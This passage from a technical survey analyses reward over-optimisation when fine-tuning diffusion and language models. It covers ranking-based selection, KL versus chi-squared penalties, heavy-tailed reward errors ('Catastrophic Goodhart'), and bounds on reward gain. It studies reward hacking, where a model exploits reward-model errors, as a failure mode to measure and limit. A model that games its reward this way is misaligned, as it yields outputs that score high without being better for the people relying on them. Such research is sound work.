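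Anil and colleagues generate a batch of images and train on those with the highest rewards, which avoids computing a KL divergence. The paper proves that the accepted images follow a tilted distribution with a reshaped reward. If the better of two images is kept, for instance, the reshaped reward is proportional to the logarithm of the fraction of ordinary images that score lower. Only the ranking matters, so an extremely high score has no more effect than one just high enough to rank in the same place.

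The main method trains only the early, noisier part of denoising and uses the base model for the rest. The early steps are easier to learn but less predictive of the final reward. For generated molecules, the variance in stability not explained by the current sample fell only from 0.134 to 0.131 over the first half of denoising, then to 0.085 by the three-quarter mark. On Stable Diffusion 2, the method scored 8.8 per cent higher than the base model on matching the prompt and did better than standard reinforcement learning.

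*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) attributes over-optimisation in fine-tuning partly to the KL penalty itself, because it only lightly penalises a model that drops some kinds of image. Dropping one of two equally common kinds adds only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the penalty. To address this, the paper alternates between searching for varied, high-reward samples and training the model on them. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2026) keeps the KL penalty and instead improves the estimate of how much each denoising step contributes to the final reward.

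### When a KL penalty fails

Even a perfectly enforced KL penalty does not ensure that a higher reward means better samples. The main evidence comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a language model against the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. With $D = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, this score followed $D(a - bD)$ for best-of-$n$ and $D(a - b\log D)$ for reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning gave no better score at a given divergence than stopping early, though they cautioned that this might depend on the training settings.

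Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's error has heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose that the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Take the base model and, once in every thousand samples, replace its output with one whose error exceeds a million. The average reward rises by about 1,500. The KL divergence is at most

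$$0.001\times\log 10^{18} \approx 0.04 \text{ nats},$$

and 99.9 per cent of the outputs are as good or bad as before. Pushing the threshold higher while making the replacements rarer sends the reward to infinity and the divergence to zero. No choice of $\lambda$ prevents this, because $Z$ is infinite and the tilted distribution does not exist. Wenpin Tang's condition on $Z$ rules out exactly these cases. Kwa and colleagues also measured language reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, for which a KL penalty can work.

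Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

In the heavy-tailed example it is about $10^{12}$. Their guarantee assumes that the reward and the true quality have a correlation $\rho > 0$ on the base model's samples. Measure both in standard deviations from their base averages. The reward is then $\rho$ times the quality plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an uncorrelated error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimisation can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

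$$\text{gain in quality} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{gain in reward} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}}{\rho}.$$

The guarantee covers only mild optimisation. With $\rho = 0.8$ and Gaussian scores, choosing the best of 4 draws gives a chi-squared divergence of 1.3 and a guaranteed quality gain of 0.44 standard deviations. Choosing the best of 50 gives a divergence of 24 and no guaranteed gain, although quality would rise by 1.8 standard deviations if quality and reward were jointly Gaussian. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a chi-squared penalty limited reward hacking better than a KL penalty in four settings, including a language model.

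Wenpin Tang derives the optimum for a general class of such divergences. For chi-squared, the optimum is the base density multiplied by $1 + (r(x)-\mu)/(2\lambda)$, with negative values set to zero and the constant $\mu$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This weight grows linearly with the reward, whereas under KL it grows exponentially.

### Which limits apply to noise

The heavy-tailed failure is less of a threat when the samples come from Gaussian noise. If the reward is $L$-Lipschitz in the noise, the concentration bound for such functions makes its tails light. The derivation of the tilted distribution then yields a limit on over-optimisation. Since $J(q)$ never exceeds $\lambda\log Z$, the average reward can rise by at most $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL} + L^2/(2\lambda)$ for every $\lambda$, and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives

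$$\text{gain in reward} \;\le\; L\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\mathcal N)} .$$

The same limit applies to the reward's error, using the error's own value of $L$. A method that keeps its noise distribution within a KL budget therefore also limits how much of its reward gain can come from error, though nobody has measured this $L$ for an image reward. If a search ends in a single vector, both the KL and the chi-squared divergence are infinite, so neither guarantee applies.

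Gao and colleagues' finding about early stopping applies less directly here. On FLUX, the moment-and-spectrum penalty did more than stopping early could have. This is probably because Gaussianity penalties prevent noise faults that would spoil the image under any reward, whereas the language models lost quality because their reward models were wrong.
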